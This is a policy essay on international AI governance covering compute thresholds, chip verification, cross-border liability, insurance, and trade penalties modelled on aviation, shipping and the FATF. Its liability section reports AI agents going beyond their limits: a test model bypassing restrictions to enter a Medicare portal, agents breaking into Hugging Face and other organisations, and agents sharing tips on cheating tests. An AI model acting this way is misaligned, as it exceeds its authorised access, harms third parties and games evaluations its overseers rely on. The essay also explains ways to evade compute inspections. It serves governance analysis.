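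The average may also exaggerate what a small developer can do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the largest gains came from methods that work best at large scale, so companies with little computing power benefited much less. But a small developer can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. If someone could distil C5 with the same 3%, which is far from certain, the copy would take 9 × 10^23 FLOP and fall below all three thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that a developer can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and training thresholds don't count that compute.

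Meanwhile, the compute used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A regulator who wants to cover only the leading companies must therefore raise the threshold fivefold each year. One who wants to cover a fixed level of danger must lower it tenfold each year, on Ho's estimate. If both started at 10^25, after two years the first regulator's threshold would be 2.5 × 10^26 and the second's would be 10^23.

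The EU already faces a conflict between these aims. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, in April 2026, tens of models were about to pass the existing threshold and the Commission had not committed to changing it. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, but does not specify which aim should guide the change.

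Anderljung and colleagues suggested using compute only as an initial way to find models that deserve attention, then refining the method with other features. Recognition between states would work best with a low common threshold for notification and a second decision, based on capability tests, about which models need a licence. Members could then disagree about whether a model needs a licence and still know that it exists.

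### What a foreign auditor could check

An auditor would start with the statutes, which are public and quick to read. The exemptions and starting dates matter as much as the duties. Illinois's law, for example, requires annual independent audits, but only from 2028 (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*).

An auditor would next check whether the regulator has the staff and powers to apply the law. The EU would do well on powers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office also gained powers to investigate, demand information and carry out inspections over certain AI systems. The auditor should also ask whether officials use such powers. *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026)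 reports that on 24 August the AI Office sent leading laboratories formal requests for details of their security. An auditor could read the replies and see what officials did about them. To test competence directly, the auditor could give the staff a model with a planted flaw and see whether they found it. Even a good result wouldn't rule out a mistake about a particular model, as the FAA's record shows.

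Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, compare the total with the makers' sales records and leave cameras to record any chips being removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could begin immediately if governments allowed access. Later, chips could instead prove their location remotely. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where it was. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answers.

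A register misses chips that were never recorded in it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) raises concerns about smuggled chips, which leave no formal records, and about military sites that governments won't open. To limit diversion, the United States now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

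Reports from data centres can show who is using the chips. One model is an American rule of 19 November 2026, described in Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), although the rule's purpose is to keep computing power from China and certain other countries. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has customers from those countries, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. A licence is necessary once such customers can use more than a set amount of computing power, roughly that of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't escape the rule by dividing one site into several. But a customer can hide behind another company, or rent from several unconnected providers.

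**Computing records.** The most informative check is an account of what every chip did. The data centre logs its jobs, and inspectors rerun parts of some of them to see whether the results match. They then add up the unexplained chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, C5's training run needs about 21 million chip-hours. A centre with 50,000 such chips has 108 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. If inspectors can confirm the use of 95% of them, the remaining 5.4 million are too few to hide the run.

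But four such centres would together have almost 22 million unexplained hours, enough for the whole run if engineers could train across all four. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state that wanted to cheat would spread its training in this way, and think inspectors may have to watch even fairly small centres. They suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside it and a link to the outside that is fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for the constant updates that joint training requires.

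Low thresholds make the accounting much harder. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the chip-hours in one of these centres to rule out a secret run of 10^24 FLOP there. Lowering a threshold to keep up with better algorithms would therefore require more intrusive inspection.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think governments could use the human sources with little preparation, but that cheats could probably get around the technical ones until researchers improve them substantially. The human sources are limited too, because a small, loyal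 team may keep a secret.

### Models in-house and models in the open

Computing records can show that a company trained a model, but much less about how the company uses it afterwards. California partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A foreign auditor could check that the summaries arrived and that someone read them. But because the company writes the summaries, the auditor would need access to its internal systems to know whether they were complete.

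Open-weight models cause a different problem for recognition. Barnett puts the parameters of the leading open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If its regulator allowed Corvane to publish C5's parameters, people could copy them even in countries that had refused a licence. Regulators could ground the 737 MAX, but they could not recall copies of a model, and Barnett argues that a state could not even prove to others that it had deleted its own copies. It would be sensible to exclude open-weight releases from any recognition scheme for the most capable models, and to require several regulators to agree before such a release.

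### Secrets and the home regulator

Nearly every check is more reliable when the inspector sees more, but an inspector who reruns a training job needs its code and data, which are among the things a rival would most like to steal. Trager and colleagues propose making the home regulator a "firewall" between companies and international officials. Outsiders would then have to trust that regulator about the models that worry them most.

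Updating the standards could still give secrets away. Suppose a company, Corvane, finds a way to train with a tenth of the usual computation. Its government knows that a threshold of 10^25 operations should fall to 10^24, but proposing the change would reveal to every rival that a tenfold gain was possible. Trager and colleagues think it might be enough for the home regulator to know about the discovery until it starts to spread. In the meantime, a foreign company that found the same method could train an equally dangerous model below the threshold, and its own regulator might not notice.

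Besides nondisclosure agreements and restricted access, Trager and colleagues take several remedies from the way the International Atomic Energy Agency handles intelligence. A government could brief only the head of the IAIO and a few colleagues. Powerful states would make sure they trusted these people before they were appointed. A government could also recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason, as governments give the nuclear agency findings without revealing their sources. Trager and colleagues admit that an unexplained recommendation would persuade fewer people. The nuclear agency kept the ability to judge for itself whether the intelligence was true, and the IAIO would need technical staff who could do the same.

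The comparison is also weakened because governments that gave intelligence to the nuclear agency were usually exposing another country's programme. An AI regime would require them to reveal their own companies' methods, which they have much less reason to do. States that refused could instead inspect foreign developers themselves, as the FAA assesses foreign aviation regulators, but they would need the foreign government's permission.

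Technology may eventually ease the conflict. Inspectors could rerun jobs inside a small data centre that both sides had secured, so neither could carry anything away. Special chip features could let an examiner test a model without seeing its parameters, and confirm that it was the same model the company had deployed. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state, and most of the methods they review need years of research. They add that physical access can often make up for missing technology. For now, governments that want strong assurance would have to accept more intrusive inspections. Those that won't could still let foreigners verify chip counts and security arrangements, which reveal little about how a model works.

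### States that cannot check for themselves

Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would only receive licences issued elsewhere. Their regulators would still need enough expertise to read a foreign licensing file and ask sensible questions. Other countries could help them build it, as has happened in aviation. After ICAO found problems in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses.

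A small country that does have a developer could hire the IAIO to monitor it, as Talvia did. The IAIO would then be judging a regulatory system in which its own staff did the technical work. Trager and colleagues place certification and monitoring in different parts of the organisation, which reduces the conflict of interest, but a bad finding would still embarrass both the IAIO and the state.

Small states could protect themselves better by waiting for two capable regulators to approve a model. If each independently missed a dangerous flaw one time in ten, both would miss it one time in a hundred. But if the second regulator only read the first one's report, or if both relied on Corvane's own tests, the chance of both missing it would stay close to one in ten.

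## Could liability reach across borders?

If every regulator misses a dangerous flaw, the people it harms can still sue. But the developer may be in another country, and events in 2026 show how hard such a lawsuit could be.

On 18 June, an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing accessed non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The model was researching public medical spending and bypassed restrictions, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports. The model had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient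 records.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki and used it to swap tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents that attacked the model repository Hugging Face in July had also got into four accounts on other online services. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations.

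### Who could sue over the Medicare portal?

The obvious claimant is the Australian government, which had to investigate the breach and check its systems. It could sue in an Australian court, which would normally apply Australian law to harm that occurred there. But the model didn't injure anyone or break anything, so the government's losses are purely financial, and common-law courts are reluctant to award damages for such losses when they result from carelessness. The government would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty to prevent these losses, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused them.

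In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot intend or know anything in law. In a criminal case, a prosecutor would have to prove intention or knowledge by whoever deployed the agent. Hattie thinks this would be very difficult when the agent does something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. In Britain, the London law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the main hacking statute, which dates from 1990, may not cover a company that recklessly releases a harmful system.

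Australia could instead sue OpenAI in California, where the company is based. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue. A claimant usually needs losses of at least $5,000 within a year, but the cost of investigating a breach counts toward that total. The Australian government might therefore have a better claim under American law than under its own.

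It would still have to deal with intent. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) examine how the same statute applies to the Hugging Face breach and note that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system breaks in. They think a claim of recklessness is plausible because OpenAI deliberately ran capable hacking models with reduced safeguards and a link to the outside world. One precedent they cite is a 1991 case in which an appeal court upheld the conviction of a programmer whose self-spreading program had damaged university, government and military computers without further instructions.

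The Medicare claim is weaker. OpenAI had asked that model to find information, not to break into anything, so it is harder to argue that the company knowingly took the risk. The Act also rules out civil claims for negligent software design, and OpenAI could argue that this covers a badly trained model. Hugging Face's case would also be easier because it and OpenAI are both American, so no judgment would need to be enforced abroad.

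If Australia sued at home and won, it would have to ask a California court to enforce the award under state law, because Australia has no treaty with the United States on enforcing judgments. California courts usually enforce foreign awards of compensation if the original court was fair and had jurisdiction over the defendant. But the state's statute on foreign judgments excludes fines and penalties.

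That exclusion affects Australia's plans. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government intends to create an AI safety regulator with power to impose "significant penalties". The government is also considering a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Prosecutors would only have to show what precautions were missing, which would avoid much of the difficulty over intent. Yet Australia could collect a penalty only from assets within its reach, such as money that Australian customers owe the developer, so a developer that did no business there could ignore the penalty.

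Liability across borders only helps victims who find out they were harmed. Australian systems did not detect the Medicare breach, and two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing before the company reviewed its records. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that negligence law can discourage developers from looking for such incidents. A company that investigates its risks creates evidence that a future plaintiff can use. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, since a written risk analysis can be a good defence against a charge of recklessness. Such a record would hurt a careless company, which may be why a legislature has to require it. Australia expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics.

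### Similar laws in many countries

If countries adopted similar liability laws, victims could sue at home and developers would face much the same duties everywhere. The EU has gone furthest in this direction. Under its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold after 9 December 2026, a victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but need not prove fault.

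The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. If the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, the court must presume a defect unless the manufacturer disproves it. A clear technical standard in EU law would therefore help victims as well as regulators.

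When a product comes from outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, and so may not have to enforce a judgment in California.

The directive has narrow limits, however. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data. They cannot claim for property they use exclusively for work, or for data they use for work at all. Suppose the criminal who used Corvane's model C5 had wiped the records of a hospital in Germany. A patient injured because doctors lacked the records might have a claim, but the hospital would not. The directive would not have helped if the Medicare portal had been German either, because the victim was a government agency, the model was not on the market, and it destroyed no data.

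Organisations must rely on each country's ordinary fault-based law. In 2022 the European Commission tried to make fault-based claims easier by proposing an AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a proven breach of duty had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*), saying that it foresaw no agreement. Agreement looked unlikely even among EU members, which already share a parliament and a supreme court, so a worldwide liability code is a remote prospect.

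Agreement on technical standards could bring liability laws closer together without such a code. American courts already consider voluntary standards in negligence cases, and Kierans and colleagues trace this to the rule that care must be reasonable, not merely usual. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not providing a working radio, although few tugs had one. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost in a storm. Judges in Sydney and San Francisco could consult the same international specification to decide what a careful AI developer would have done.

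They might still disagree about the rest of the case. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect even US states to differ on whether a developer must pay when a criminal misuses its model, as they have differed over gun manufacturers' liability for mass shootings.

### Agreeing on courts and judgments

Countries could keep their own liability rules and agree only to enforce each other's judgments. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 creates such a system. It took effect between the EU and Ukraine in September 2023, for Uruguay in 2024 and for Britain in July 2025. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it. Neither China nor Australia had signed it by the end of 2025.

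Under the convention, a claimant who wins in one member state can take the judgment to a court in another, which must enforce it without rehearing the case. The second court checks that the case had an accepted connection with the first state. If the parties had no contract, one accepted connection is that the act that directly caused the harm took place there. This connection applies only to claims for death, physical injury and damage to tangible property.

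A judgment about the Medicare portal would probably fail this test even if Australia and the United States both joined the convention. Computer files are not tangible property, and OpenAI could argue that it acted in the United States. The judgment would need another connection to Australia, such as OpenAI having defended the case there without disputing the court's jurisdiction. The convention also excludes privacy claims, and courts can refuse to enforce damages that punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim.

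Besides recruiting more members, governments would therefore need to add a rule for digital harm that lets a court hear a case if the damage occurred in its country. The United States would have the most to lose from this rule, because its companies would be defendants in many of the cases.

Foreign victims can avoid having to enforce a judgment abroad by suing where the company is based, but the court may decide that the case belongs in their own country. After a gas leak in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, victims went to court in the United States to sue Union Carbide, the American company whose Indian subsidiary ran the plant. A New York judge decided in 1986 that India was the more suitable place for the case, and the company settled there in 1989 for $470 million. Victims of an AI accident would have a better argument for keeping their case in America, since the training records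 and the engineers who could testify would probably be there.

### One party pays, and must insure

Governments settled most of these questions for nuclear power and oil tankers before accidents happened. Treaties name one party that must pay for damage even if nobody proves it was at fault, require that party to have insurance and limit how much it owes. They specify which country's courts hear the claims, and other member countries must normally enforce the judgments.

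| | Nuclear power | Oil tankers |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The operator of the plant, and nobody else | The ship's registered owner |
| Which courts decide | Normally those of the country where the accident happened | Those of the countries where the oil did damage |
| Extra money | Public funds, under some of the treaties | A fund paid for by companies that receive oil by sea |
| Limit | At least €700 million for the operator under the revised Paris Convention | About $280 million per spill, or $1 billion where an additional fund applies |

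The oil treaties are the better precedent because victims use them regularly. Governments began negotiating them after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, and the international funds have since dealt with more than 150 spills. Fishermen and hotel owners can claim directly from the ship's insurer and the fund without proving that a captain was careless.

Compensation falls short in the worst cases. When the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, about €172 million was available, but Spanish courts later put the losses at more than €1.5 billion. Spain also won a judgment against the ship's London insurer, but an English court refused to enforce it in 2023 because it conflicted with an earlier English ruling in the insurer's favour. Claimants can therefore fail to enforce a judgment abroad even when a special treaty covers their claims.

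The nuclear treaties have a much thinner record. The Soviet Union had joined neither of the main ones when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid no compensation to foreign victims. Japan also belonged to none when the Fukushima accident happened in 2011. Japanese law made the operator, TEPCO, liable without limit but required it to hold only ¥120 billion in financial cover for the site. TEPCO has since paid out over ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much, largely with money from a state-backed fund.

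The United States has had a national scheme for nuclear liability since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Kierans and colleagues explain that it caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, now about $16 billion. The cap helps victims get compensation quickly but does not limit the damage itself. Kierans and colleagues add that a nuclear operator stays liable for harm caused by outsiders if its security was inadequate, and they want the same rule for AI developers whose models others misuse.

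*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a nuclear-style regime for "Critical AI Occurrences". Only the developer of a frontier model would be liable for such an event, strictly and up to a limit. Victims of C5 could claim from Corvane without working out whether a cloud provider or another software company was also at fault. The paper argues that developers can prevent these events most cheaply. Making one party liable would also reduce lawsuits and keep premiums down, because only the developer would have to insure against the event.

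An international liability regime for AI would have to solve two problems that nuclear reactors do not pose. The first is establishing that AI was involved, since an AI system's part in a cyberattack may stay hidden, while the time and place of a reactor meltdown are obvious. The second is deciding who should pay when a user abroad downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and causes harm. If the original developer alone were liable, it might stop releasing such models, but if the user were liable, the victim would often recover nothing.

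An AI liability treaty might also have to work without the United States, which has most of the leading developers. The United States stayed out of the current oil spill liability treaties and relies on its own 1990 law. If it stayed out of an AI treaty too, victims could still sue American companies under the treaty, but could collect only from assets in member countries.

### Making governments pay

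The 1972 Space Liability Convention makes the state that launches a space object pay for any damage the object does on the ground, with no need to prove fault. The state is liable even if a private company built and launched the object. The victims' government, rather than the victims themselves, presents a claim to the launching state, and the two governments negotiate.

A government has used this procedure against another only once. On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite *Cosmos 954*, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed just over C$6 million for part of the clean-up costs. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability. If the two had failed to agree, Canada could have asked for a claims commission, but the commission's decision would have been binding only if both sides had agreed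 in advance to be bound by it.

A similar treaty for AI would have made the US government liable to Australia for the Medicare intrusion. That would have given the US government a financial reason to supervise OpenAI's tests, and Australia would not have had to prove the company's intent. But liability would be harder to assign for a model than for a rocket, which has a launch site, because a model can involve several countries. If an American company publishes a model, a French company retrains it and someone in Brazil runs it, the treaty would have to specify which of the three governments pays.

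States already have a more general duty under customary international law to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not cause serious harm in other countries. The classic case concerns a smelter at Trail in Canada, whose fumes damaged farmland across the border in Washington State. Canada accepted responsibility for earlier damage and paid $350,000. A tribunal later awarded the United States another $78,000 and ordered controls on the fumes.

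This duty requires a state to take care, not to guarantee a result. Australia would have to show that the US government failed to take measures a reasonable government would have taken, and states have not agreed what those measures are for AI. They also disagree about how far the duty covers digital harm, especially when there is no physical damage. Finding a court would also be hard. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. The Trail case went to arbitration because both governments agreed to it.

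An agreed international standard would strengthen governments' weak duty to take reasonable care. A government that had endorsed testing rules and then ignored them would struggle to argue that it had met this duty.

### When the harm exceeds a company's assets

Even if courts in every country enforced foreign judgments, liability would deter too little where the potential harm is greatest. Suppose a release has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected loss to the world is $10 billion. But a developer worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion, and it has a financial reason to consider only a twentieth of the expected harm.

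Now suppose the company could halve the risk with a $2 billion safety measure. The measure would save the world an expected $5 billion, but the company only $0.25 billion. A company that considered only its own liability would refuse to pay for it. Lawyers call a defendant in this position judgment-proof.

How well liability deters a company also depends on the company's own estimate of the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the developers most eager to release may be those that wrongly believe their models are safest. The threat of damages would hold back a cautious developer but have little effect on an overconfident one.

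Compulsory insurance turns a distant, uncertain loss into a regular premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the law has to require the insurance because a company has no interest in insuring against damages it could never pay. It cites evidence that such requirements work in other industries. One study it lists, by the economist Judson Boomhower, examined an insurance requirement for oil and gas producers in Texas. The requirement reduced production among small companies and substantially improved their environmental results, while larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production.

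The effect would be greatest for small AI developers. With the same 0.1% risk, a developer worth $1 billion has an expected loss of $1 million. If it had to buy $50 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $50 million, and less if it could show the insurer that its model was safer. For the developer worth $500 billion, the same policy would add little to what it already stands to lose.

Insurers could not cover the whole risk. In 2025 the world's reinsurers, which insure insurers, had well under $1 trillion in capital combined. Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that insurers usually demand a cap on liability and may supervise their customers less than supporters hope.

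**Punitive damages for near misses.** The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When a model causes a harm that suggests a much larger one was possible, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the risk the developer took.

In the example above, the company's expected loss is $9.5 billion too low. If the release also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that the company can survive, punitive damages of $95 billion after such an accident would make up the difference, since 10% of $95 billion is $9.5 billion. But if the chance is only 1%, the damages would have to be $950 billion, which the company could not pay. Weil's remedy therefore depends on smaller accidents being fairly common.

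*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that courts have never used punitive damages in this way and that doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. It adds that judges and juries would have to estimate how closely the small accident was related to the large one, and that related accidents may be hard to find. It also questions whether such an indirect and noisy signal would make developers more careful.

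The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. After a near miss that did $1 billion of damage, a court might award $9 billion in punitive damages, less than a tenth of what the example requires. Many countries also refuse to enforce foreign punitive awards, and the Hague convention allows this.

**Government as insurer.** *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* would instead have the government cover the risks that private insurers won't, as governments already do for terrorism and nuclear accidents. Developers would pay the government a fee based on how dangerous their work was, so they could save money by making it safer. The paper suggests estimating the danger by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. A developer in a country with no such scheme would pay nothing, so governments would again need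 to coordinate. The paper also accepts that no government could pay compensation after a catastrophe that ended humanity. The fee could still influence developers before such a catastrophe, but a licence could do that too.

### Protection from lawsuits as a reward

While other proposals use liability as a threat, Ball would offer relief from it to attract developers to private certification. A certified company would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models, but would remain subject to other laws, such as those on consumer protection and civil rights. Ball chose tort claims because the proposal mainly concerns the gravest harms, namely physical injury and the loss of property through fraud or cyberattacks.

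This safe harbour would protect Corvane if a customer used C5 to attack hospitals. It would not have covered the Medicare intrusion, where OpenAI was running its own test and no customer had misused anything.

Ball's scheme is voluntary, so its appeal depends on how much companies fear the lawsuits it protects them from. If Corvane expected misuse claims to cost $200 million a year and certification to cost $50 million, it would join. If courts usually dismissed such claims, it would have little reason to. The scheme therefore works best in a country where liability is already strong. Even there, Van der Merwe and colleagues see a risk that companies protected from lawsuits will have less reason to do more than the certifier asks, and that safety practices could stop improving while they are still immature.

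An American safe harbour would not automatically defeat foreign claims. If C5 were used against a hospital in Lyon, the hospital could sue in France. The court would normally apply the law of the place where the damage occurred, so a protection created by Congress would be no defence. If Corvane had money or customers in France, the hospital could collect.

If all of Corvane's assets were in the United States, the hospital would need an American court to enforce the judgment, and the court might refuse because American public policy protected the company. Congress could also forbid enforcement, as it did in 2010 for foreign defamation judgments that conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech or with Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post. If an AI safe harbour had a similar clause, foreign victims could collect only from assets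 in their own countries. Victims in the EU would probably still recover something because it is a large market, but those in a small country where Corvane had no business might get nothing, even though they had no vote on the law that protected it.

Other governments might then protect their own developers just as generously, so that American companies would not have an advantage. Two conditions could limit this. A country could require certified developers to carry insurance or pay into a fund open to victims everywhere, much as nuclear operators must insure in return for a cap on what they owe. It could also promise not to apply its safe harbour to foreign judgments for compensation. The IAIO could require both for its certificate, which would give the 2023 proposal the liability rule it lacks. The United States would then have to accept that foreign courts could make its certified companies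 pay.

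## Would trade restrictions make states comply?

A government would accept that condition, or any other the IAIO set, only if losing its certificate would cost more than keeping it. Let *C* be what a state pays to comply, *p* the chance that it loses its certificate if it doesn't, and *L* the value of the trade it would then lose. Complying makes economic sense when

*C* < *p* × *L*.

If *C* is 2, *p* is 0.5 and *L* is 10, a state that breaks the rules can expect to lose 5, which is more than *C*, so it complies. If markets worth 70% of *L* then leave the group, *L* falls to 3 and the expected loss to 1.5. That is less than *C*, so the state now does better by breaking the rules.

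The value of *p* depends on politics as well as auditing. Suppose auditors catch 80% of failures. If the other members act on every finding against a small country, *p* is 0.8. But if they need a large country's trade so badly that they act on only one finding in ten, *p* is 0.08, and *L* would have to exceed 25 to outweigh the same cost of 2.

A government can also pass a law and not enforce it. Suppose this costs 0.5 and auditors notice with probability *q*. If *L* is 10, the government expects to lose 0.5 + 10*q*. When *q* is below 15%, that is less than the 2 that real compliance would cost. Governments have made all of these calculations in aviation, shipping and banking, the three fields that served as models for the IAIO.

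### Aviation: bans on airlines from failing states

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) began compulsory audits of governments' safety oversight only in 1999. Its auditors check a country's aviation law, its licensing and whether officials resolve the safety problems they find. If a regulator can't properly oversee the country's airlines, ICAO can publish a "significant safety concern", but it can't stop anyone from flying.

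Governments with large markets can press other countries to meet safety standards by restricting access to those markets. The US Federal Aviation Administration has assessed foreign regulators since 1992. When a country fails the assessment, its airlines may not add routes to the United States, though those already flying there can usually continue under closer inspection. American airlines must also stop selling seats on that country's flights under their own flight numbers. The EU has published a list of banned airlines since 2006, and for some countries it covers every airline.

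Governments respond to these penalties, though not always quickly. India lost its top American rating in January 2014, hired more inspectors and regained the rating 14 months later. Mexico took 28 months to regain its rating, from May 2021 to September 2023. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, readmitted the first of them in 2009 and cleared the last in 2018.

It is harder to tell how much safer the penalties have made flying. Trager and colleagues present the fall in yearly accidents since 1944 as a success of the ICAO system, but 1944 was a year of war, and the penalties came almost half a century later. In between, airlines replaced piston engines with more reliable jets, pilots began to train in simulators, and engineers developed radar and cockpit alarms that warn of high ground and other aircraft. Airlines also had their own reason to avoid crashes, which frighten passengers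 away. Trager and colleagues credit national regulators, airlines and airports with much of the direct effect on safety. A better test of the penalties would compare countries that failed an American assessment with similar countries that narrowly passed.

Aviation also suits this kind of enforcement unusually well because an airliner has to land at an airport, where officials can see which country it comes from and refuse to let it leave.

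### Shipping: port inspections and flags of convenience

A ship follows the safety law of the country that registers it, known as its flag state, and owners can choose almost any country. Some countries run "flags of convenience", registries open to foreign owners who may want low taxes, cheap crews or lenient inspectors. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's shipping capacity. Because a registry earns fees from each ship, its government has a reason to be lenient. Trager and colleagues fear that governments will compete for AI companies in the same way.

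Port inspections have limited this race. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled its whole cargo of oil. Four years later, European maritime authorities agreed in Paris to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships and detain unsafe ones. They rank flags on white, grey and black lists by how often their ships fail inspection, and they inspect ships from badly ranked flags more often. Delays cost owners money, so a respectable flag is worth paying for. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have both reached the white list, so open registries can be safe.

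The IMO's audits of flag states, compulsory since 2016, give port authorities more information. The IMO cannot enforce its rules itself, but Trager and colleagues point out that foreign ports can detain or turn away a non-compliant state's ships. Even ships from compliant states may face costly inspections after visiting a non-compliant state's harbours.

Shipping law also discourages countries from leaving the system. Under the main treaties, ports must apply the same rules to ships from non-member countries as to all others, so a country that quits does not free its ships from those rules. Trager and colleagues cite maritime regulation as a field where governments have successfully written enforcement into domestic law.

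The system fails when a ship doesn't need the ports that would inspect it. Since 2022, hundreds of ageing tankers have carried Russian oil to buyers who don't apply Western sanctions. Many sail under obscure or false flags, with insurance that may never pay, but European ports can't deter the owners of ships that never call there. Similarly, trade restrictions would put little pressure on a state whose AI companies sold mainly to uncertified countries.

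### Money laundering: the grey list and the black list

Trager relied most on the FATF in December 2026. The FATF asks its members to apply stricter checks to dealings with countries on its black list, but it places no formal restriction on grey-list countries. In both cases, much of the pressure comes from banks. A bank that mishandles a high-risk customer can be fined billions of dollars and lose the relationships it needs to process dollar payments. Banks may therefore find it safer to drop customers in a listed country altogether.

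To decide which countries to list, the FATF sends experts from other governments to rate a country's laws against 40 recommendations and its results on 11 outcomes. A country can come under review if it has poor ratings on 20 recommendations or low effectiveness on six outcomes. A listed country must complete all or nearly all of an agreed plan to get off the list. By 2022 the FATF had publicly identified more than 80 jurisdictions, and more than 60 of them had made the required changes.

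FATF (2022) reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012. Far fewer were using those laws well. The table covers 120 jurisdictions assessed since 2013.

| | Satisfactory laws | High or substantial effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Other jurisdictions | 73% | 14% |
| All | 76% | 21% |
| All, on revealing who owns companies | 52% | 9% |

The FATF complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach, as we would expect from the calculation about unenforced laws. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had finished assessing their own money-laundering risks less than a year before the experts arrived. It would therefore be ordinary for the invented state of Talvia to have an adequate AI law and a weak regulator.

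The gap between law and practice is probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests. The FATF updated its ratings of countries' laws when those laws improved after an assessment, but took the effectiveness ratings from the original visits. Countries that had just passed a law also had little time to use it. Even so, an AI regime that measured its success by counting new laws would greatly overstate its achievements.

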